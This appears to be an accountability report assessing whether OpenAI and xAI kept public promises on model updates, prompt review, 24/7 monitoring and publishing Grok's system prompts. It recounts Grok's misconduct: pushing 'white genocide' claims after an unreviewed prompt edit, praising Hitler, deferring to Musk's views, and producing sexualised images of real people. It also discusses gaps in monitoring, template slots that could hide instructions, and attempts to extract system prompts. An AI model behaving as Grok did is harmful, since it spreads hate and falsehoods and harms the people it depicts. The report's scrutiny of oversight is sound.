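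The passage Willison quoted is not in the 7 August entry today. OpenAI may have edited the entry, or Willison may have quoted another page of release notes. Either way, the current logs are not a complete record of what OpenAI told users at the time, and anyone using them as evidence should also look for dated copies or quotations.

Many users were upset by the removal of GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted one who said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August Altman said OpenAI would restore it for Plus subscribers. Four days later it was back for all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He later told Platformer that OpenAI had "definitely screwed some things up in the rollout".

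The final retirement was more orderly. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Fifteen days' notice was better than none, but in May 2026 the company gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Altman's pledge of "plenty" of notice is hard to judge because he had never defined the word.

OpenAI announced the August withdrawal, but made the mistake of giving people no time to adjust. This didn't clearly break its promise to announce changes "proactively". The word suggests that users should hear about a change before it affects them, but OpenAI promised no minimum notice.

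### Sensitive chats and the hidden switch

GPT-5 came with a router, software that chooses which model answers a message. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed "buggy routing" within days of the launch. According to Platformer, Altman also said that month that ChatGPT would start showing which model it was using.

In September OpenAI extended routing to sensitive conversations. It had given some warning on 2 September, when it wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. It didn't give a start date.

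Users noticed the switching before OpenAI announced it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that many paying customers were angry at losing their chosen model partway through a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. Turley said the system could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

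The Decoder pointed out that emotional topics include much more than acute distress. A user grieving for a pet might trigger the switch without being in any danger. In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, one subscriber complained that they were paying for GPT-4o but couldn't keep a chat on it.

OpenAI did not mention the safety routing in the ChatGPT release notes until 3 October, when it announced that many of the routed messages would now go to an improved GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model.

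A user who selects GPT-4o and gets an answer from GPT-5 has experienced a bigger change than most updates would cause, although OpenAI could argue that routing isn't an update because each model stays the same. OpenAI had a good safety reason to move people in distress to a model that handled such conversations better. That could justify overriding the user's choice, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI, which had announced the plan in advance, waited for complaints before saying that the test had begun.

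### A cut in thinking time

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and ChatGPT lets paying users choose how long the model spends doing so. More time can produce a better answer but makes the user wait longer. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time for two of GPT-5.2's settings, Light and Standard, because it had found that users preferred faster responses. Standard was the default, so the cut affected anyone who had selected the reasoning model and not changed the setting. OpenAI also shortened the Extended setting by mistake.

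OpenAI disclosed all of this in a single entry on 4 February, 25 days after the first cut. By then it had shortened Standard again, on 3 February, and was restoring Extended to its earlier level.

OpenAI couldn't have announced the Extended error before it knew about it, but the cuts to Light and Standard were deliberate, and it could have announced them the day it made them. It was updating its release notes during this period, and on 22 January, 12 days after the cut, it promptly told users there that GPT-5.2 Instant would sound more conversational. Users waited more than three weeks to learn that the model was spending less time on their questions at the default reasoning setting.

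The eventual entry is unusually candid, with dates, reasons and an admission of error. But the public record may be incomplete, because outsiders would have struggled to establish what had changed and when without OpenAI's account. Any other change that OpenAI never disclosed would be missing from the logs.

### Verdicts

As of October 2026, we cannot tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise of an opt-in alpha phase. We found no public evidence of one for a chat model, but OpenAI could have run one privately. The Health waitlist would count only if the promise is interpreted loosely.

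**Based on evidence up to August 2026, OpenAI has only partly kept its promise to announce model updates, and some announcements came late.** It announced many small changes promptly and described them better than before. But it did not mention the o4-mini update in its release notes until it withdrew the update, and it disclosed deliberate cuts to thinking time up to 25 days after making them.

**In June 2025, OpenAI kept its promise to explain the known limitations of its updates, but it later stopped doing so consistently.** By August 2026, it had released at least five small chat-model updates whose release notes had no limitations section.

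## xAI's promises of reviewed prompt changes and a round-the-clock team

In May 2025 an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. xAI promised to stop employees changing the prompt without review and to set up a team that would respond to bad answers at any hour. Less than eight weeks later, in July, Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI switched off Grok's replies 16 hours after the update it blamed for the failure. xAI has published very little about the internal work that both promises concern, so most of the evidence comes from the July failure, job advertisements and former employees.

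### The edit of 14 May

X users can ask Grok a question by tagging @grok in a post, and it replies publicly. xAI merged with X in March 2025, and Musk merged the combined business with his rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026, according to Nolan's *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies so that it gave a particular response on a political topic. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate. Grok answered with a paragraph about claims of genocide against white South African farmers, for which there is no evidence, and never mentioned baseball.

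xAI explained what had happened the next day, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced. It said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would add checks to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". It was also "putting in place a 24/7 monitoring team" to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed, so that it could respond faster.

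In a code review, a colleague reads a proposed change before it goes live. xAI wrote that it already had such a process for prompt changes and that someone had "circumvented" it, but didn't say who or how. Grok told one user that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt, so its answer isn't evidence. To keep its promise, xAI had to make the existing review impossible to skip, for example by having its software reject any prompt change that a second person hadn't approved.

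A similar problem had occurred in February, when users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line thinking it would help, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025). He had a point about openness, since users could complain about the line only because they could read it. But the line was already live when they found it, and a review is supposed to catch such lines beforehand.

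A single unreviewed prompt change would break the review promise once the new checks were in place. The monitoring promise commits xAI to round-the-clock coverage but is vague about the result. In its statement, xAI didn't say when it noticed or reversed the May edit, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a later response was faster.

### How Grok came to praise Hitler

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. That weekend the company added instructions to Grok's public prompt, telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

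In its technical explanation, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, xAI traces the trouble to a different change, an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. The update affected code that runs before the model receives a user's post, and caused the software to add 11 old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use.

xAI ran experiments to find out which of these instructions did the damage, and it named three lines, which Willison (2025) also quoted. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. If someone had already posted hate speech in a thread, these lines pushed Grok to continue in the same spirit when it should have refused.

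On 8 July Grok wrote that Hitler would be the best historical figure to deal with "anti-white hate", and embraced the name "MechaHitler". Members of Congress later wrote that in one hour it had repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times. xAI disabled @grok at about 3:13 PM that day. Late on Friday 11 July it apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported.

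There are other explanations. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that making a chatbot more politically incorrect will produce a flood of politically incorrect posts. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which fits xAI's account that the bot copied the tone of the people around it. These explanations are compatible, and the old line about political correctness and the similar one xAI had added a few days earlier may have reinforced each other.

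### What a review should have caught

The cause matters because a review could have stopped some of these changes but not others. Review protects a company much better against employees who act without permission than against bad ideas from its leaders. If the weekend instruction was to blame, a review might not have helped, because the reviewer would have been looking at a change that Musk wanted. He had been promising for weeks to overhaul Grok, which he accused of parroting the media.

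The 7 July update is a better test. It changed the instructions the model received by changing other code, so on a narrow reading of the promise, nobody modified the prompt. But users can't tell whether new instructions come from an edited prompt or from code that adds to it, and a review that covers only the prompt file would miss another change like this one.

If the approved prompt has 20 lines and a code update adds 11 more, a reviewer who opens the prompt file still sees only the original 20. Comparing the complete text that the model receives before and after the update would reveal all 11 additions. Software could do this automatically and hold back any update that changed the text without approval. xAI could sensibly have added this check after the May incident, when it had just learned that someone could get around its review.

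xAI has not disclosed whether anyone reviewed the July update. If a colleague approved it without noticing its effect on the prompt, the review took place and failed. If nobody looked at it, xAI broke its promise, at least on the broader reading. The incident is consistent with both.

Testing could also have caught the problem. xAI wrote that its standard procedure before changing @grok was to run evaluations, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It didn't say whether it had done this for the July update. After the shutdown, it simulated the threads that had triggered the problem and confirmed that it was gone. A similar simulation with hostile threads before release would have had a good chance of exposing the fault.

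The company also said it had introduced further "pre-release processes", but did not describe them. xAI released its next model on 9 July, the day after the shutdown, without a safety report (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025), so outsiders got no more detail about these processes.

### How long the response took

xAI's monitoring team was meant to step in when every other safeguard had failed, as happened on 8 July. The times below come from xAI's account, Czopek and Engadget, converted to Pacific time where necessary.

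| Time | Event | Time since the update |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July, about 11 PM | The update goes live | None |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices bad replies and starts to investigate | 13 hours at most |
| 8 July, about 3 PM | Grok's account calls its earlier posts "an unacceptable error" | 16 hours |
| 8 July, about 3:13 PM | xAI disables @grok | 16 hours |
| 8 July, about 4 PM | Grok's account announces that work to remove the posts is under way | 17 hours |
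| 11 July, late evening | xAI apologises and explains the cause | 4 days |

It would be unfair to blame a monitoring team for all 16 hours. xAI hasn't said when the first bad reply appeared, and the old instructions did most of their harm when users gave Grok hateful posts, so there may have been few bad replies overnight.

The delay after xAI noticed is harder to excuse. Even if staff saw the first bad replies just before noon, they took more than three hours to disable @grok. At the pace the members of Congress described, Grok could have repeated the same trope over 300 times by then. xAI said it acted because of "increased abusive usage", so the problem was probably growing and may have looked manageable at first. Switching off a popular feature is also a big decision for whoever is on shift, and a monitoring team is of little use at night if nobody on it has the authority to do it.

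The July posts praised Hitler by name, so software could have found them with a simple word search. A team that reads answers at random can miss rare failures. If one reply in 1,000 is hateful and a monitor reads 500 an hour, the chance of seeing at least one is about 39 percent in the first hour and 78 percent after three. xAI seems to have tightened its filters only after the posts appeared. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account posted that "since being made aware of the content" xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The same post credited the "millions of users on X" with helping the company identify problems quickly.

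That credit suggests xAI still relied heavily on the public to find faults, as it had in February. In its technical explanation, xAI also calls feedback from users a significant help. It says "technical staff" monitor @grok, but doesn't mention a dedicated team or night shifts. That detailed account of how xAI supervises Grok would have been an obvious place to mention the round-the-clock team if it had existed by then.

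The next problems came within a week. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet and answered "MechaHitler", which had become a meme. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. On 15 July xAI wrote that it had "spotted" these issues, changed the prompt and was "actively monitoring" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) described the prompt change as a response to criticism, so it is unclear whether xAI's own monitoring found the faults first. Unlike the May failure, which came from an unauthorised edit, these arose from the model's searches.

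### What Congress asked xAI

On 10 July 2025, a mostly Democratic group of House members wrote to Musk demanding answers about the recent updates to Grok, as Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025) reported. On 21 July, 14 senators and two House members sent him a separate letter about Grok's antisemitic posts. In that letter, which is on a U.S. Senate website, they reminded him that xAI had promised in May to add checks on prompt changes, and asked, "What checks and measures did xAI enact?" They wanted written answers by 11 August.

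xAI apparently didn't answer the letter's questions. At a hearing a month after the deadline, Senator Jacky Rosen, who had led the letter, said that xAI "failed to answer any of our questions" (Office of Senator Jacky Rosen, *Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit to Not Using AI Bot*). *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (Hendrix, 2025) dates the hearing to 10 September. Rosen's statement could mean that xAI sent nothing or that it sent a reply that avoided the questions, and it doesn't rule out a later answer.

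xAI may have had checks to report and still refused to answer. The letter was a request with no penalty for ignoring it, and lawyers often advise companies to say little about an incident that could lead to lawsuits. But the question was narrow, and xAI could have answered it in a few sentences without revealing anything sensitive. If the checks existed, it had good reason to describe them, because it was selling Grok to the government. Axios' *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language* (2025) noted that xAI had secured a $200 million contract with the Defense Department the week before.

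### Looking for the monitoring team

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A company hiring enough people for a round-the-clock team usually has to advertise.

xAI has advertised jobs that sound similar. In January 2026 it sought a supervisor in Bastrop, Texas, who was comfortable with "365 24/7, US shift operations". But the advertisement, xAI's *Supervisor, Safety* (2026), is for someone to lead the staff who moderate posts on X and handle customer support. It makes no mention of watching Grok's answers. These staff might notice an offensive reply from Grok while moderating the network, but that is different from having the job of looking for one.

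The closest match to the promised round-the-clock team is xAI's advertisement for a *Manager, Safety Operations*, which a job site first listed in March 2026. The manager would lead a team that acts on content breaking the company's terms of service, and the advertisement names both X and Grok as products to keep safe. But much of the work is training Grok to enforce the rules on other people's content. The manager would work five days a week, including one weekend day, and the advertisement doesn't mention nights.

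In April 2026 xAI described its monitoring more directly. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley about child safety, xAI's Fernández (2026) listed "proactive monitoring of public interactions with Grok" among the company's continuing efforts. The letter is good evidence that xAI claimed to watch Grok's public replies almost a year after its promise. But the company was defending itself to a Senate committee chairman. Software could do most of the monitoring, and Fernández doesn't say how many people work on it, at what hours, or whether they look for anything besides child abuse.

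None of this shows that the team doesn't exist. xAI could have staffed it with existing employees or with contractors hired through another firm, which would leave little trace in public job listings.

### What former staff describe

Former employees describe safety work at xAI in bleak terms, although most of them were not discussing the two promises. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed request for comment.

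The safety team's job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. It may not have been the team that monitored Grok's answers, so its size doesn't show that xAI broke its monitoring promise. But two or three people could not have covered every hour of the week on top of their other work, so any round-the-clock monitoring team must have included other staff.

In the same investigation, two people said that safety staff at X struggled to work out which xAI team to contact with concerns. A 24/7 team for incidents with Grok's answers should have been the obvious place to call, especially for colleagues in the same merged company. The staff's concerns were largely about image editing, which led to Grok undressing real people in pictures, so they may have been looking for a different kind of specialist, but it is still surprising that they didn't know where to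 start.

In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), published in The Verge, an anonymous former employee said that engineers immediately "push to prod", meaning they release changes straight to the live product, and that for a long time this involved no human review. Another former employee told Field that little safety review of the models remained beyond basic filters.

If the first man was describing prompt changes after May 2025, xAI broke its promise. He may not have been, because his complaint covers engineering in general, and "for a long time" could refer to a period that ended before May 2025. His complaint also conflicts with xAI's statement that it had a review process for prompts even before the May edit, unless xAI seldom followed that process. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, Musk gave a different reason for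 the departures, saying that xAI had let some people go in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution".

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in April 2024, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, claiming that the company fired him for raising safety concerns. His lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight allege in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, called AI safety "useless" and resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4 shortly before the July incident. They also allege that Grok's outburst resulted from clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed political bias, not from bad code as xAI had said, and that xAI added those instructions without fixing the underlying model.

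Kim moved to the safety team full-time that July and worked there until Ba dismissed him on 15 September, so he was well placed to see how xAI responded. But he has a financial interest in the case, which includes a claim for lost shares, and a complaint presents only one side. Nolan says Ba, who left in February 2026, led xAI's research and safety efforts. That is hard to reconcile with Kim's description of him.

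The staff accounts also disagree about Musk. Kim's lawyers say that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his instructions. Field's source said that Musk regarded safety as censorship and was actively trying to make the model "more unhinged". Kim and the source may both be honestly reporting what they saw from different parts of the company.

The complaint is detailed, but it doesn't cover who had to approve prompt changes or whether anyone monitored Grok's answers at night. If the case goes to trial, xAI may have to hand over records of how it handled the July incident, which could be more informative than anything now public.

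### Verdicts

**As of June 2026, we cannot determine whether xAI kept its promise to stop employees changing Grok's prompt without review.** The July update changed Grok's instructions, but xAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone reviewed it. The strongest evidence against the company is the former employee's account of changes going live without human review. That account would be much stronger if it gave dates and clearly referred to prompts. A record showing who approved the July update, and whether they saw the added instructions, would probably change this verdict.

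**As of April 2026, we cannot determine whether xAI set up its 24/7 monitoring team.** xAI has said that staff monitor Grok, but there is no public evidence of a round-the-clock team. The slow shutdown in July makes it doubtful that an effective one was working by then. A staff rota, or testimony from someone who worked the team's night shift, would settle whether it existed.

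## xAI's promise to publish Grok's system prompts

After the unauthorised edit of May 2025, xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and let the public comment on "every prompt change". Outsiders can check this promise far more easily than xAI's promises about internal review and monitoring, because the prompts are public. xAI soon posted them and updated them several times that year. But the published files left out the instructions that xAI later blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler, and by late September 2026 the company hadn't updated the files for ten months.

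### What xAI put on GitHub

TechCrunch reported in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* that xAI would also publish a changelog. xAI gave no deadline for posting each change and didn't say whether the public would see it before it took effect. But the promise covers "every" change, so xAI breaks it if even one never reaches GitHub.

xAI put the prompts in a repository, a shared folder that keeps the earlier versions of its files. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, reproduces four files from the repository as of 16 May. One contained the instructions for Grok's chat assistant. The others covered the DeepSearch research feature, a button on X that explains a post, and the @grok bot. The bot's instructions described it as "extremely skeptical" and limited its replies to 750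 characters.

The repository's history is more useful than any single version of the files. Each time xAI changes the files, GitHub records a commit showing the date and the lines added or removed. A reader can look up the published instructions for a given week and test whether a new line had the intended effect. xAI would also struggle to rewrite the history unnoticed, since GitHub users had made 500 copies of the repository by September 2026.

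The system worked well in mid-July 2025, after users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI posted its corrections as commits, which Willison quoted. One required Grok's responses to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added "even when asked" to that instruction, and readers could see that revision too.

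Users also spotted for themselves a more controversial change, a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported their objections on the morning of 8 July, about seven hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies. Publishing the prompt didn't prevent the failure, but it let people criticise the instruction while it was in use.

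The public can comment on the prompts, as xAI promised, though xAI never promised to respond. In September 2026 the repository had 66 open issues (public comments or complaints) and 27 open proposals to edit the files.

### The instructions that never appeared

xAI blamed the July failure on old instructions that an update had added by mistake. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that one of them, the line about offending people who are politically correct, appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts.

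The omission misled people who were trying to explain the failure. On 10 July Willison guessed that the cause was two lines in the published prompt, one about media bias and one about politically incorrect claims. Two days later he added that xAI blamed different lines, which he couldn't have considered because xAI had never published them.

xAI has a partial defence. It may have stopped using the old instructions before it created the repository, and it couldn't knowingly publish text that it didn't know it was using. But the instructions Grok received did change on 7 July, and no commit showed the change. By the wording of its promise, xAI fell short that night, even if only by accident.

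Willison wanted the repository to update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt, and called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job". Automatic updates would have revealed the July instructions only if they had included the complete text sent to the model.

xAI also left out the prompts for Grok's personas, characters that users can choose to talk to. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for a romantic anime girl, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist", among others. xAI might argue that a persona is a separate character and not Grok itself. That would be a narrow reading of a promise about Grok's prompts, especially when the conspiracist's instructions told it to convince users that a secret cabal controls the world. A reader who relied on GitHub would have had no idea that xAI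 had written them.

### What a template can hide

The published files are templates with slots that software fills in when someone uses Grok. Most are easy to justify. One slot takes the current date, and another takes the user's instructions, which xAI couldn't publish without invading that person's privacy. But the chat assistant's template from May 2025 also has a slot named `dynamic_prompt`, and the file doesn't show what text goes there or where it comes from.

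In this invented example, the template has two fixed lines and one slot.

| Published template | What the model receives on Monday | What the model receives on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| You are Grok. | You are Grok. | You are Grok. |
| Slot: `dynamic_prompt` | Nothing | Recommend a paid subscription whenever you can. |
| Keep your answers short. | Keep your answers short. | Keep your answers short. |

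On Monday night an employee changes a setting in other software, which now fills the slot. Grok starts advertising subscriptions, but the template hasn't changed, so GitHub records no commit and the public has no change to comment on.

There is no evidence that xAI has used the slot to hide anything, and it could have an innocent purpose, such as adding instructions for a temporary feature. xAI could settle the question by publishing every text that its own software can insert, except users' personal information.

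Outsiders sometimes try to check a published prompt by asking the chatbot to repeat its instructions, but this is unreliable. In July 2025 a user of Grok 4 Heavy found that it wouldn't show its prompt. That seemed to contradict xAI's Babuschkin, who had written in a since-deleted post, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". Willison later added two innocent explanations. The app might have failed to display parts of the prompt properly, or Grok 4 Heavy might have been running searches that returned the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. He concluded that nobody outside the company could tell for sure.

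### Ten months without an update

xAI was already updating the published prompts irregularly in autumn 2025. In late October, its GitHub page showed that they had last changed on 2 September. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* dated the next known update to 17 November and reported that the additions included a ban on "snarky one-liners". xAI released Grok 4.1 on the day of that update, according to *Grok (chatbot)*, an encyclopedia article.

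The last known update to the prompts was on 18 November 2025, according to a copy of the company's GitHub page from 23 September 2026. By then the page carried the name SpaceXAI, which *The Ultimate Guide to Grok Bot* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes as the SpaceX division formerly known as xAI. Two earlier sources are consistent with that date. In January 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reported that xAI had last updated Grok's published safety guidelines two months earlier. At the end of May, the *grok-prompts* page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks software projects, dated the last commit to six months earlier and rated the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive".

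The company was still using GitHub. It updated three of its other repositories on 10 September 2026, including the one for the algorithm that chooses posts for X's main feed.

Meanwhile, xAI kept releasing Grok models and products. This table lists the known releases between the last update and 23 September 2026.

| Release | Date | Where xAI published its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19 November 2025 | Possibly in the update just before its release |
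| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026, the date of its model card | No update to the prompt repository |
| Grok Build, a coding tool | Code released in July 2026 | In a separate repository |
| Grok Bot, an assistant for office work (early version) | 11 August 2026 | No update to the prompt repository |

Grok 4.20 matters most here because it is a general model, like those whose prompts xAI had published before. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports safety test results, which do not replace the system prompt. Grok Bot is less like the chatbot that prompted the promise. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) announced the full version on 2 November, after the latest available date for the repository.

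xAI would not have broken its promise if Grok's prompts had stayed the same throughout those ten months, since it would have had no changes to publish. This is very unlikely. xAI had updated the prompts on at least four occasions in the six months after it first posted them. The original chat template also contained details that go out of date quickly, such as the name of the model and a statement that xAI had no products beyond those listed. In addition, *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts that outsiders have extracted from chatbots, includes one for Grok 4.2, apparently the same model as Grok 4.20. An extracted prompt may contain errors, but it's further evidence that xAI wrote new instructions and didn't post them.

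A published prompt that might be out of date is much less useful as evidence. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI over sexualised images that Grok made of her, which she publicly objected to in January 2026. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) describes the system prompt as central to her claim. Her lawyers allege that the prompt placed no restrictions on adult sexual content and told Grok to "assume good intent". They drew on instructions that xAI had posted publicly, according to AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk’s xAI*. Without the repository, they might have had to wait for a court to order xAI to disclose the prompt. But the posted text dates from November at the latest, so xAI could argue that Grok was following different instructions by January.

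The lawsuit also shows why a company might regret publishing its prompts, and it may give xAI a reason not to resume the updates. It can't be why the updates stopped, because they stopped months before the plaintiff's lawyers published the claim.

### The Grok Build release

The best evidence that xAI still publishes some prompts is the code it released for Grok Build. In July 2026 users discovered that running this tool in a folder could upload the folder's entire contents to xAI's storage. One user reported that it had uploaded their passwords, documents and photos. xAI disabled the feature and released the tool's code, which Willison measured at 844,530 lines. He found two prompts in it, one for the main model and one for the subagents to which it delegates parts of a task.

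This was a substantial disclosure. It included the software around the prompts, so a programmer could see how the tool puts its instructions together. But xAI released everything in a single commit, so readers couldn't see how the instructions had changed before then. The subagent prompt also told the model not to reveal the prompt's contents to users, even though it was now public.

The instructions for Grok Build, a coding tool, don't make up for the missing chat prompts. xAI made its promise after a failure in Grok's public replies on X, and these instructions don't show how the company now steers those replies.

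### Credit from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, tracks whether AI companies publish their prompts. The July edition of its *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covered xAI's unauthorised edit. The November edition credited xAI with publishing prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the explain button and the @grok bot, and also listed text that xAI adds when other companies' software uses Grok. It said that xAI "regularly releases the full text" of the prompt used across its Grok products.

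"Regularly" was slightly generous but fair at the time, but "full text" was already wrong, because Willison had reported the missing July instructions four months earlier and the institute's own list contained no persona prompts. xAI then stopped updating the repository in the same month that the institute praised it, so anyone who relied on that assessment in September 2026 would have wrongly thought that xAI was still publishing its changes.

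The institute would need to check a promise about every change again after each major release, because a one-time score only suits a promise to publish a document once. Each time, it would record the date of the last update and the newest model whose prompt is public, both of which take a few minutes to find.

### How other companies compare

When xAI first posted its prompts, it was ahead of nearly all its rivals. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a Verge article from May 2025, said xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies it had checked that made their prompts public. The Future of Life Institute's November edition found no transparency about the prompts of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the "only major AI lab" to publish the prompts for its chat products. He may have overlooked xAI's repository,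 but a reader looking for current prompts would have reached the same conclusion.

Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since 2024 and committed to logging changes. The November indicator counted three updates each for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic has kept adding prompts for later models, and in April 2026 Willison used them to write detailed notes on the changes between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Because Anthropic posts the prompts on a web page, he first had Claude turn them into separate files with made-up commit dates so that he could compare versions on GitHub. xAI's format was better suited to such comparisons, but Anthropic had published new prompts to compare.

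Anthropic's disclosure has limits too. The institute noted that the published prompts don't apply to developers who use Claude through its programming interface, or API. Willison had found that Anthropic left out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which can affect its behaviour as much as the rest of the prompt.

The companies also differ in which products they cover.

| Company | Chat assistant | Text added for developers using the API | Coding tool |
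|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Published from May 2025, with no known update after November 2025 | Published by November 2025 | Published in July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Published since 2024, without tool descriptions | Not covered by the published prompts | Not published with the tool's code, which was still closed in December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Not published as of November 2025 | Not published as of August 2025, when a user extracted what seemed to be the text | Published with the tool's code |

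OpenAI's coding instructions include a rule against mentioning goblins and raccoons unless they are relevant, so companies evidently don't regard all their prompts as valuable secrets. Companies may be more cautious about the prompts for chat assistants because these deal with politics, sex and other subjects on which a single line can cause a scandal.

Under Measure 7.1 of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model. The report must include the system prompt, the principles the model should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. Companies can satisfy this measure without publishing any of this information.

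xAI hasn't made publication part of its own safety policy either. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) named system prompts as a safeguard but left them off its list of information that it "may publish". xAI (2026) again counted them as a safeguard in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, which follows the EU code's terminology, and again made no promise to publish them. The commitment therefore rests on a statement that the company made during a scandal, and no published policy requires anyone at xAI to keep the repository current.

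### Verdict

**xAI at first kept its promise to publish Grok's system prompts, but had let it lapse as of 23 September 2026.** It posted the prompts quickly and updated them for six months, although it never published all of them and left out the change behind its most serious failure. After November 2025, it released at least one new general model without updating the repository that holds the prompts. Proof that Grok's prompts hadn't changed since then would overturn this verdict. If xAI posted the missing versions with their original dates, the verdict would improve to kept in part or kept late.

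## X's promise to stop Grok undressing real people in images

Around New Year 2026, X users used Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. In January X announced that it had stopped Grok's public account from editing pictures of real people in this way. Reporters began testing Grok the same evening. The public account soon stopped responding to most of the obvious requests, but Grok's app and website, which the ban did not cover, kept producing sexualised images.

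### How many images Grok made

xAI gave all users Grok's image generation and editing tools in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) describes. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between then and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

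The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images. One picked out images containing women and the other classified those images as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, classed 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies a total of just over three million. Its figure is higher partly because it included images of men and children and covered two more days.

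The lower estimate is the safer one to use for images of women. But both estimates count sexualised images without measuring how many of the people depicted had consented, and some users may have edited pictures of themselves.

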